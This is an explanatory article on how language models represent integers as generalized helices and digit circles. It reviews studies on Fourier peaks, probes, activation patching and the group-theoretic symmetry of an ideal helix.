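# Helical number representations in language models as a case of imperfect symmetry

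## What do groups, symmetry and number tokens mean here?

A number representation is the vector, a list of up to several thousand coordinates, that a large language model uses to represent a whole number such as 7 or 42. In several open models, these vectors form a regular shape in which one direction tracks the size of the number and several circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) named this shape a generalized helix in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Each circle is the standard picture of a cyclic group, a mathematical structure in which counting eventually returns to its start. Counting through the whole numbers never does, so the cyclic structure fits them only in part.

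### Number tokens and the residual stream

Before a language model processes any text, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of one, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in a large table, and that row is the token's embedding. Training sets the entries, and nothing in the table's design marks 8 as the successor of 7. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) stress in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that a standard model learns number embeddings without access to the numbers' values, so whatever numerical order the embeddings have comes indirectly from patterns in text.

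The embedding is only the starting point. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position carries a running vector, and a stack of layers revises it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for this running vector and the picture that goes with it, in which each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ performs the update

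$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the attention layer and $m$ that of the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). Attention combines vectors from the current position and earlier ones, and it is the only part that moves information between tokens. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. In the prompt "34+52=", the vectors for 34 and 52 sit at their own positions while the answer has to come out at the equals sign, so attention must carry something about both numbers there.

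An activation is any vector inside the network at a given layer and position. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream and the matrices that interact with it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A circle in the number representations may therefore lie at any angle to the coordinate axes, so researchers have to search for the plane that contains it.

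The tokenizer determines which numbers have their own vector. Llama 3 has one token for every integer from 0 to 999. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, has one for each integer from 0 to 361 when a space precedes the number, and Pythia-6.9B, another open research model, has one for each from 0 to 557. The odd stopping points come from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Which numbers get a token therefore depends on how often they appear in the training text, and the result can be haphazard. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) mentions that 710 may get a token while 711 does not. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer splits 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1.

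Llama 3 avoids this by splitting longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 2164 becomes 216 and 4. Qwen and Gemma, two other open model families, use one token per digit, so 99 takes two tokens and 100 takes three (*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, 2026). In these models, 42 has no row of its own in the embedding table.

These choices affect arithmetic. Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5, whose tokenizer also groups digits from the left, on adding seven- to nine-digit numbers, and its accuracy was 75.6%. When they inserted commas that forced the groups to start from the right, where the units are, accuracy rose to 97.8%. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoid this complication by studying only single-token numbers, so their results apply most directly to those.

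### Groups, with and without wrap-around

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, so $(a+b)+c$ equals $a+(b+c)$. One element, the identity, must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The integers form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity and −7 as the inverse of 7. This group is infinite, since starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1 never leads back to 0.

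The remainders after division by 10 form another group. Its elements are 0 to 9, and addition wraps around at 10, so 7 + 5 gives 2. The inverse of 7 is 3, because 7 + 3 gives 0. Adding 1 ten times leads back to the start. This group is written Z/10, and Z/T stands for the remainders 0 to T−1 with wrap-around at T. Mathematicians also call the integers cyclic, because 1 and its inverse generate all of them, but here "cyclic" refers only to finite groups that wrap around.

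The remainder of a number $n$ after division by T is its residue, $n \bmod T$. For T = 10 and numbers from 0 upward, the residue is the last digit. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the terms. In 47 + 38 = 85, the 5 comes from 7 + 8 = 15, and any two numbers ending in 7 and 8 have a sum ending in 5. The reason is that the two numbers can be written as $10p + r$ and $10q + s$. Their sum is $10(p+q) + (r+s)$, and the multiple of ten does not affect the last digit.

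Unlike last digits, the first digits of two numbers don't determine the first digit of their sum. Both 14 + 15 and 14 + 19 add two numbers that begin with 1, but the sums are 29 and 33. Taking residues mod 10 preserves addition but discards size, since 7, 17 and 107 all become 7. The last digit also determines a number's residues mod 2 and mod 5, because 2 and 5 divide 10, but not its residue mod 3, which is 1 for 4 and 2 for 14.

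A group action is a rule by which each element of a group moves the points of a set, consistently with the group's operation. The integers act on the number line by shifts. The element 3 moves every $n$ to $n+3$, and shifting by 3 and then by 5 has the same effect as shifting by 8. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) gives the example of Z/12 acting on the months, where a shift by 3 takes November to February.

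A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property unchanged. Shifting the number line leaves distances unchanged. For example, 4 and 9 are as far apart as 104 and 109. A relation between two numbers has translation symmetry when it depends only on their difference. In a model with single tokens only for the numbers 0 to 999, this symmetry can hold only within that range, because adding 1 to 999 gives 1000, which has no token of its own.

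A matrix representation turns the elements of a group into matrices. It assigns an invertible matrix to each element in such a way that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For Z/T, an obvious choice is to rotate a plane by 360/T degrees per step:

$$R_T(g) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos(2\pi g/T) & -\sin(2\pi g/T) \\ \sin(2\pi g/T) & \cos(2\pi g/T) \end{pmatrix}.$$

With T = 10, each step is a rotation of 36 degrees, so the element 7 is a rotation of 252 degrees and the element 5 is a rotation of 180 degrees. Together they make 432 degrees, which is a full circle plus 72 degrees. This is the same as the rotation for 2, the remainder when 7 + 5 is divided by 10. For T = 5 a step is 72 degrees, and for T = 100 it is 3.6 degrees.

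If the point (1, 0) stands for zero, the rotation for $n$ moves it to $(\cos(2\pi n/T), \sin(2\pi n/T))$. A cosine and sine pair that repeats every T numbers is called a periodic component. For T = 2, each step is 180 degrees and the sine is zero at every whole number, so the even numbers all fall on one point of the circle and the odd numbers on the opposite point.

The word "representation" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Machine-learning researchers use it for the vectors inside a network, and mathematicians use it for the rule that assigns matrices to group elements. Storan and colleagues, whose work joins the two fields, use both senses in one abstract. From here on, "number representation" always means a vector that a model holds for a number, and "matrix representation" always means the mathematicians' rule.

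### The Fourier transform of a list of vectors

Suppose someone takes the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on in numerical order and wants to know whether anything in them repeats. The discrete Fourier transform answers this for every candidate frequency. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, apply it to a list of $N$ embeddings $e(0), \dots, e(N-1)$. Written out term by term, it is

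$$F_\nu = \frac{e(0) + w\,e(1) + w^2 e(2) + \dots + w^{N-1} e(N-1)}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad w = \cos(2\pi\nu) - i\sin(2\pi\nu),$$

where $\nu$ takes the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to (N−1)/N.

The frequency $\nu$ counts cycles per number, so a frequency of 1/10 means a period of 10. The factor $w^n$ in front of $e(n)$ moves around a circle by a fixed angle each time $n$ increases by 1. If the list contains a pattern that repeats at that frequency, the terms of the sum reinforce one another; otherwise they cancel. The squared length of $F_\nu$ is the power at that frequency.

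As a small example, suppose the numbers 0 to 9 have vectors that depend only on parity, (3, 1) for even numbers and (1, 1) for odd ones. Each vector is then the sum of a constant part, (2, 1), and a part that alternates between (1, 0) and (−1, 0). At frequency 0, the constant part adds up and the alternating part cancels, which gives a power of 50. At frequency 1/2, which is period 2, the factor also alternates between 1 and −1. Multiplying by it gives the alternating part the same sign in all ten terms, so they add up to give a power of 10. At the other eight frequencies, everything cancels and the power is zero. The two powers sum to 60, the same as the squared lengths of the ten vectors, so together they account for the whole list.

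Embeddings from a real model have some power at every frequency, so researchers look for Fourier peaks, which are frequencies with much more power than their neighbours. The result can depend on how many numbers they analyse. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a clear period-2 peak in GPT-J with 360 numbers but not with 361. With N numbers, the available frequencies are multiples of 1/N. When N is odd, none of these equals 1/2, so a period-2 pattern spreads over the frequencies on either side. Kantamneni and Tegmark call their Fourier analysis preliminary for this reason, and base their case for period 2 on later experiments that intervene in the model.

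### Components, probes and patches

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires no assumption about periods. It finds the direction in which a set of vectors spreads most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions gives a compact approximation. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, use PCA to reduce GPT-J's 4,096 coordinates to 100 before fitting a helix.

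A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, while the model stays fixed. Fu and colleagues train one to predict $n \bmod 10$ from the embedding of $n$. They also prove that a Fourier peak does not guarantee that the probe will succeed, because the average vectors for the ten last digits may lie well apart while the individual vectors scatter so widely around them that the groups overlap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that even a property that a probe can decode may play no part in the model's output.

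Activation patching tests for such a part directly. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the second prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the first. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information that affects the answer.

With numbers, one can run the model on 17 + 52, replace the vector for 17 with the vector for 34, and measure how much the model's score for the answer 86 rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead insert a vector computed from their fitted helix. If it works nearly as well as the model's own vector for 34, the fit has kept most of what the model uses for that sum. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that inserting an activation from the correct run into an altered one shows what is sufficient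 to restore the answer, while the reverse swap shows what is necessary to keep it.

### The puzzle

Counting up from 0 never leads back to 0, and 1000 follows 999. A straight line could represent the order and size of the numbers, and nobody tells a language model to arrange its number vectors in circles as it learns to predict text. Yet part of each vector does behave as if counting wrapped around. On the period-10 circle, 7, 17 and 27 have roughly the same position, while other parts of their vectors keep them apart. The group Z/10 describes this circle well but is a poor description of the whole number. The integers under addition don't wrap around, so they don't account for the circle. The puzzle is why a concept that doesn't wrap around has vectors that partly do, and what kind of explanation can cover both parts of the vector.

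## What do language models' representations of numbers look like?

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the vectors that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B use to represent the numbers in addition problems such as 34 + 52. On the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama answers 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-J, because its simple MLP layers make single neurons easier to interpret.

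### Peaks, a line and a jump at 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 359 and collected the residual stream after the first layer, layer 0. They used this layer's output rather than the embeddings because earlier research had found that the layer is important for processing numbers. They then took the Fourier transform of each coordinate across the numbers in order and averaged the results. The spectrum has sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and substantial power at low frequencies. Among the numbers from 0 to 99, the similarity between two numbers' vectors also rises and falls with the gap between the numbers, most visibly with a period of 10.

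Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn one fixed vector per word. Their probes for the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 were also nearly perfect in trained language models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

The numbers 7 and 17 fall at the same points on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used PCA to look for other structure in the vectors. For the numbers 0 to 99, position along the first principal component is nearly linear in the number, so this component is a magnitude direction. The distance between two vectors also grows with the gap between their numbers, proportionally among the one-digit numbers and less than proportionally over the whole range up to 99.

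When Kantamneni and Tegmark included the three-digit numbers, the first principal component jumped sharply at 100. The number of digits changes there, but 99 and 100 differ by 1 like any other neighbours, so their sizes would not lead one to expect a jump. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different part of the space, and they fitted their helix only to the numbers from 0 to 99.

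### The formula and the fit

The generalized helix combines the line and the circles in one formula. For a number $a$, the predicted vector is

$$h(a) = C\,B(a)^{T},$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right].$$

The superscript $T$ turns $B(a)$ from a row into a column. $B(a)$ is a list of nine values computed from $a$ alone. For $a = 25$ it is [25, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 1]. The matrix $C$ comes from the model, and each of its nine columns is a direction in the residual stream. The formula multiplies each column by the matching value in $B(a)$ and adds the results. The same $C$ must work for every number. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which is a circle drawn out along a line.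 With four periods, all the circles share one magnitude direction.

One of the nine columns, the period-2 sine, has no effect because it is zero at every integer. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) drop this sine in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* when they write down the same helix as a target for training new models.

To find $C$ at each layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the vectors at the position of the first number in the addition prompts. They reduced these vectors to 100 coordinates with PCA and used linear regression to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best predicts the reduced vectors from $B(a)$. Reversing the PCA step turned this matrix into directions in the full residual stream. They repeated the fit with every combination of one to four of the periods to see how many periods they needed to fit the data.

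The choice of period 100 rests partly on an assumption. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stand out as separate peaks, but low-frequency power is harder to interpret because any slow trend, including a straight line, also produces it. The 360-number spectrum has no frequency of exactly 1/100; the nearest periods are 90 and 120. A circle of period 100 also goes round only once between 0 and 99, so the fitted data can't show it repeating. Kantamneni and Tegmark included it because the low-frequency components are large and because, as they write in their summary, text usually gives numbers in base 10.

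The line and the circle with the longest period are also hard to separate. Over the numbers 0 to 99, $a$ and $\sin(2\pi a/100)$ have a correlation of about −0.78, so a regression can partly substitute one for the other. In GPT-J, the fitted columns of $C$ are mostly at right angles to one another, except for this pair. Circles with longer periods are generally larger.

### Patching in the fitted helix

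Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the fit keeps the information the model uses. They took problems with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted vector for the right one. They then averaged the resulting increase in the right answer's logit over 100 pairs of prompts, all of which the model answered correctly without patching.

They compared the helix with four alternatives. The first was the model's own full vector for the right number, which is a natural standard. The second was that vector reduced to its first nine principal components. The third was a fit with the four circles but no line, and the fourth was a fit with the powers of $a$ from $a$ to $a^9$. The table gives the effect at the layer where it was largest, for addition and five other tasks.

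| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles alone | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

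For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full vector, compared with 74% for PCA. This is a strong result, because PCA uses the nine directions that keep the most variation among the vectors. The polynomial has as many coefficients as the helix but recovers only 37%. A polynomial of degree nine can change direction at most eight times, while a wave of period 10 changes direction about twenty times between 0 and 99.

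Leaving out the line reduces the effect only from 7.21 to 6.83. One reason may be that the period-100 circle already gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, so the circles alone can identify any number in this range.

The helix does worse than PCA on three tasks: division by 5 with rounding down, multiplication by 1.5, and solving $x - a = 0$. On the division task, it does no better than the polynomial. The third result is surprising because the answer is just $a$, yet the helix recovers only about two thirds of the full effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the vectors may contain further structure that these tasks use and the helix leaves out.

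Several controls support the result for addition. When the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, it still beat PCA. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that each vector had the wrong value of $a$, the fitted vectors had no useful effect, which suggests the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any set of vectors. Removing the helix's directions from the model's own vectors damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

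The helical fit works for the second number in the sum as well as the first, and in Pythia and Llama it beats the alternatives at most of the sizes tested. It is much worse on GPT-J's raw embeddings than on the output of layer 0, so some of the useful structure appears only after the first layer has processed the number.

The helix fits better than PCA and a polynomial, but other curves may fit better still. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared six shapes in the same three models, using a statistical score that rewards fit and penalises unnecessary flexibility. The comparison covered 1,457 combinations of model, layer, task and quantity (such as a number in the problem or a digit of the answer). A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value, scored highest in 1,208 of them. A torus, which combines two circles, scored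 highest in 230, and the plain helix in two.

This is only limited evidence against the generalized helix. The plain helix in the comparison had one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's has four, and a ribbon includes a helix as a special case. Kumar and colleagues also took their vectors at the equals sign, where the model is forming its answer, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to vectors at the numbers themselves. The comparison still suggests that circles of constant radius are too simple.

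### A separate circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, came to circular representations by way of arithmetic errors. They noticed that language models' wrong answers often share most of their digits with the right answer but are far from it in value. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit.

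If the model held each number as a point on a line, with some noise, its errors should cluster around the right value. Levy and Geva therefore proposed that it holds the digits separately, each on its own circle. To test this, they trained a probe for each digit place. The probe is a matrix $P$ with two rows, which should map the vector $h$ of a number with digit $d$ in that place to a point on a circle:

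$$P h \approx \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}\right).$$

The angle of $Ph$ then gives the digit. The probes' training set contained 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, and the test set contained the remaining 200.

From layer 3 onwards, the probes recovered all the digits of a number correctly in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Mistral, unlike Llama, has one token per digit, so the result doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits numbers. When Levy and Geva repeated the test with digits in other bases, accuracy was typically no more than 20%, although it was relatively high for base 5. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around a single circle gave the right number less than 1% of the time. The digit probes also worked to some extent on number words such as "twenty-two", which they had never seen in training. Their accuracy on these words peaked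 at 68.6% at layer 14.

To find out whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems of the form "375 + 0 =" and reversed the part of the number's vector that lay in the plane of one digit's circle. This half turn should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so reversing the tens circle should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were close, usually with the altered digit off by one. A comparable intervention on a linear direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

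The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the intervention fails far more often than it succeeds. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may represent the number in more than one way, or that some information moves to other positions before layer 3. To get these rates, they had to multiply the reversed part by 19, which they assumed would make it outweigh any other copies of the number, so the altered vectors were quite unlike the model's own.

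### Sinusoidal probes and agreement across models

Levy and Geva's single-circle probe failed to recover whole numbers, and earlier straight-line probes had also been inaccurate. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argued that the probes were at fault. They studied the input embeddings of 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each number has exactly one embedding, so an ordinary classifier can't be trained on some examples of 42 and tested on others, and the probe has to identify numbers that weren't in its training data.

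Their solution was to give the probe a fixed list of sine and cosine values for each candidate integer. If $s_i$ is the list for the integer $i$ and $x$ is an embedding, the probe computes the score

$$\text{score}_i(x) = (W_{\text{out}}\,s_i)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

and picks the integer with the highest score. Training sets the two matrices, which map the waves and the embedding into the same 100-dimensional space. Because every integer has its list of waves in advance, the probe can give a sensible score to a number it didn't meet in training.

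This probe recovered held-out numbers with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models, and it consistently beat probes based on a straight line, a logarithm or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order. The researchers also adjusted the four embeddings that the probe misread in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model (those of 0, 4, 977 and 999) to fit the general pattern. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

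OLMo 2 32B is an exception, because its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. The model still makes errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so good arithmetic evidently doesn't require a clear wave pattern in the embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues tested only the embeddings of this model, and later layers might still build such a pattern.

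*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) measured how closely different models' representations of numbers agree. Vectors from two models can't be compared coordinate by coordinate, so the researchers computed the similarity between every pair of number embeddings within each of eight models, then compared these tables of similarities across models. In every pair of models, the tables agreed more for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens, though the Phi models matched the others less well. All the models also shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off with perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but random tokens showed no comparable agreement.

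They also designed a stricter probe. The earlier one could mix its waves freely, so its success did not prove that the embeddings follow simple waves. In the new probe, each feature has to be a single sine wave, whose frequency, height and starting point are learned in training. They tried it on numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical codes, in six models. The two sinusoidal probes recovered more than 90% of unseen numbers in most layers, and did worst in the first and last layers. When the researchers trained the new probe on all layers but one, it was close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer if that layer was an intermediate one.

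The title's "universal" is too strong. Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception. The models they tested all came from three families and were trained mainly on English.

### Telling a digit code from a value helix

The helix and the digit circles are easy to confuse because they share a circle. A two-digit number's position on the helix's period-10 circle depends only on its last digit (the 2 in 42), as does its position on the units circle of a digit code.

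The two accounts differ over the slower circle. In a digit code, the numbers from 40 to 49 all share one position on the tens circle, and 50 is 36 degrees away. On the helix's period-100 circle, each number is 3.6 degrees from the next, so 49 is 32.4 degrees from 40 but only 3.6 degrees from 50.

A Fourier analysis can easily miss this difference. In the Fourier transform of an ideal tens circle over the numbers 0 to 99, about 97% of the power is at period 100. The steps show up mainly as two small peaks, at periods of about 11.1 and 9.1, each with roughly 1% of the power. A helix with period 100 would therefore fit a digit code very well.

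Some of the results above are compatible with both accounts. Levy and Geva's half turn of the tens circle adds 5 to the tens digit, but a half turn of a period-100 circle adds 50, which changes the digits in the same way. Their failure to recover 2,000 numbers from one circle is also compatible with a helix, because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart on that circle, whereas a helix has faster circles to separate them. Of the wrong numerical answers Kantamneni and Tegmark examined from GPT-J, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. A tens digit that is off by one would produce such errors, and so would a correct position on the period-10 circle with a slightly wrong position on the slower one.

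Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where 3, 13, 23 and so on would fall. These numbers landed roughly in order, with 93 between 89 and 95. On an ideal tens circle, 93 would have coincided with 95, so this points towards a helix, although the researchers judged the positions by eye. A code with one plain circle per digit also wouldn't explain the peaks at periods 2 and 5, since the units digit would produce only a peak at period 10. But the jump at 100 makes more sense if the model is sensitive to how people write numbers, since a smooth function of value wouldn't be expected to jump there.

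*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) calls Levy and Geva's finding the most significant threat to taking the apparent geometry of magnitude at face value. It concludes that digit structure is real but secondary, because magnitude (on a logarithmic scale) explains 55–63% of the variation in distances between number vectors, while digit count explains 8–15%. But digit count is only how many digits a number has, so the comparison doesn't show how much the vectors depend on which digits the number contains.

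A successful digit probe also doesn't prove that the digit has its own circle. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions belonging to related quantities and checked how the evidence for each shape changed. In 81% of 1,330 cases the evidence did not get stronger, and they classed the shape as inherited from those quantities. Every shape they tested for the digits of an answer and for the carries fell into this group. A digit probe might likewise be detecting the periodic part of a helix that represents the number's value.

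The choice between the codes seems to matter little for learning arithmetic. Hong and colleagues trained small language models with an extra term that pushed their number vectors towards a chosen shape. Accuracy on unseen additions, averaged over the course of training, was 88.2% with the helix as the target and 84.9% with one circle per digit. Because the researchers imposed these shapes, the results don't show which one a model develops by itself.

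A more direct test would be to replace only the slow component of the vector for 42 with the one from 49. If the model uses a digit code, nothing should change, since both numbers have a 4 in the tens place. If it uses a value helix, the vector should now represent 52, because the slow component would indicate a number near 49, the units circle would still indicate a 2, and 52 is the nearest number to 49 that ends in 2.

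How much symmetry there is to explain depends on whether the model represents numbers on a helix or puts the tens digit on its own circle. On the helix, adding 1 always rotates the circle of period 100 by 3.6 degrees. On a tens-digit circle, going from 48 to 49 produces no rotation, while going from 49 to 50 produces a rotation of 36 degrees. No single rotation of that circle corresponds to adding 1, although adding 10 always rotates it by 36 degrees.

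## What symmetry would a perfect helix have, and what makes a symmetry imperfect?

On a value helix, adding 1 turns each circle by a fixed angle, whatever the starting number. To see how much symmetry this gives, suppose the formula for the generalized helix were exact and held for every whole number. The claims below about this ideal helix are derived from the formula, not measured.

### Adding one is a screw motion

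Adding 1 to $a$ multiplies the cosine and sine of a periodic component by the rotation matrix $R_T(1)$, as the angle-addition formulas show. This turns the circle by 360/T degrees. The point also moves one step along the line, so the combined motion is a screw motion, like that of a bolt going into a nut.

A matrix can rotate, but it can't add a fixed amount to a coordinate unless some other coordinate supplies that amount. The usual remedy is to put a constant 1 at the head of the list. For a single period, with $\theta = 2\pi/T$, adding one is then

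$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\ a+1\\ \cos\theta(a+1)\\ \sin\theta(a+1)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\0&0&\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\a\\ \cos\theta a\\ \sin\theta a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left corner holds the shift block, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the bottom right corner holds a rotation block. Each additional period adds another rotation block along the diagonal.

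We write $S$ for the whole matrix. Its $n$th power adds $n$. The shift block then has rows (1, 0) and ($n$, 1), and each circle turns by $n$ times its usual angle. The inverse of $S$ subtracts one. Since $S^m S^n = S^{m+n}$, assigning $S^n$ to the number $n$ gives a matrix representation of the integers. Applying the powers of $S$ to the vector for 0 gives the vector for every integer. An orbit is the set of points that a group reaches from one starting point, so the perfect helix is an exact orbit of the integers. Its symmetry under that group is perfect, and it is imperfect only as a cyclic object, because no number of steps leads back to the start.

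The four circles have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The least common multiple of these periods is 100, so after 100 steps every circle is back where it began. The numbers 37 and 137 therefore share a position on all four circles, and only the line separates them. Without the line, adding 100 would change nothing, and the integers would act as Z/100 does.

This depends on the periods. The survey *A panorama of positivity* (2018) notes that a screw line, or generalized helix, is periodic if and only if it passes through some point twice. Two circles with periods 10 and $10\sqrt2$ would never return to the same pair of positions, because no whole number except 0 is a multiple of both periods. They could give every integer a different pair of positions without a line, though some integers would lie extremely close together. The circles in the fitted helix can't do this because their periods all divide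 100, so their positions repeat every 100 integers.

### Why the line is the odd part

Rotation blocks preserve length, but the shift block doesn't. For example, it takes (1, 3), of length 3.16, to (1, 4), of length 4.12. Changing the coordinates can't make the shift block preserve length, because repeated shifts make the vector grow without limit, which repeated rotations never do.

The rotation blocks also work independently. Each turns its own plane, so deleting the circle of period 5 would leave the others unchanged. The two coordinates of the shift block don't separate in this way, because the new value of $a$ is the old value plus the constant. The block leaves the direction (0, 1) unchanged but tilts every other direction, so it can't be split into two independent pieces.

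No finite group has a matrix representation like this. By a standard theorem, every matrix representation of a finite group splits completely into pieces that don't split further, and suitable coordinates make all the pieces preserve length. Storan and colleagues explain that for a cyclic group, each piece is a single complex number that either turns at a fixed rate or doesn't turn at all. In real coordinates, a turning piece is a circle or, for period 2, a change of sign. Cyclic groups can therefore produce any number of circles but not the line, so an account of number representations that uses only cyclic groups has to bring in magnitude from somewhere else. The integers under addition can produce both the circles and the line, but this requires a block that behaves unlike the rest.

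### Distances along the helix

The distance between two points on the helix follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Assume that the columns of $C$ are at right angles, that the line has a step of length $c$, and that the circle of period T has radius $r_T$. Two numbers that differ by $d$ are $cd$ apart along the line. On each circle they are separated by an angle of $360d/T$ degrees, and the straight chord between them has length $2r_T|\sin(\pi d/T)|$. The squared distance is then

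$$D^2(d) = c^2d^2 + \sum_T 4r_T^2\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi d}{T}\right).$$

The formula does not depend on the starting number, so the distances have exact translation symmetry. One example is a helix with $c = 0.2$ and a single circle of radius 1 and period 10.

| Difference | Squared, from line | Squared, from circle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.24 |
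| 9 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 16.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Here 20 is nearer to 30 than to 25, and nearer still to 29. When $c$ is above about 0.23, distance along the line outweighs distance across the circle, and 25 is nearer to 20 than 30 is. When $c = 0$, the helix collapses to a circle and 20 coincides with 30.

Psychologists described this pattern in music long before anyone looked for it in language models. Shepard (1982) argued in *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch* that a straight scale of pitch explains why tones close in frequency seem similar, but not why tones separated by special intervals sound more closely related. The simplest model Shepard proposed to explain both was a helix. Acoustics Today (2010) describes it as making one full turn per octave, with height along the axis and the note's name (C, C sharp, D and so on)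 around the circle, and traces the idea back at least to Drobisch in the mid-nineteenth century. Shepard also proposed more elaborate helices in up to five dimensions, enough for two circles and a line, and conjectured that one could exaggerate the circular part of pitch and minimise height, which means shrinking $c$ towards 0 in the formula above.

Translation symmetry allows almost no shape other than a generalized helix. In *Fourier integrals and metric geometry*, von Neumann and Schoenberg (1941) characterised every continuous curve on which the distance between two points depends only on the difference between their positions along the curve. As Tingley (1985) restates the result in *Metric Transformations of the Real Line*, such a curve in a finite-dimensional space combines circles and at most one line.

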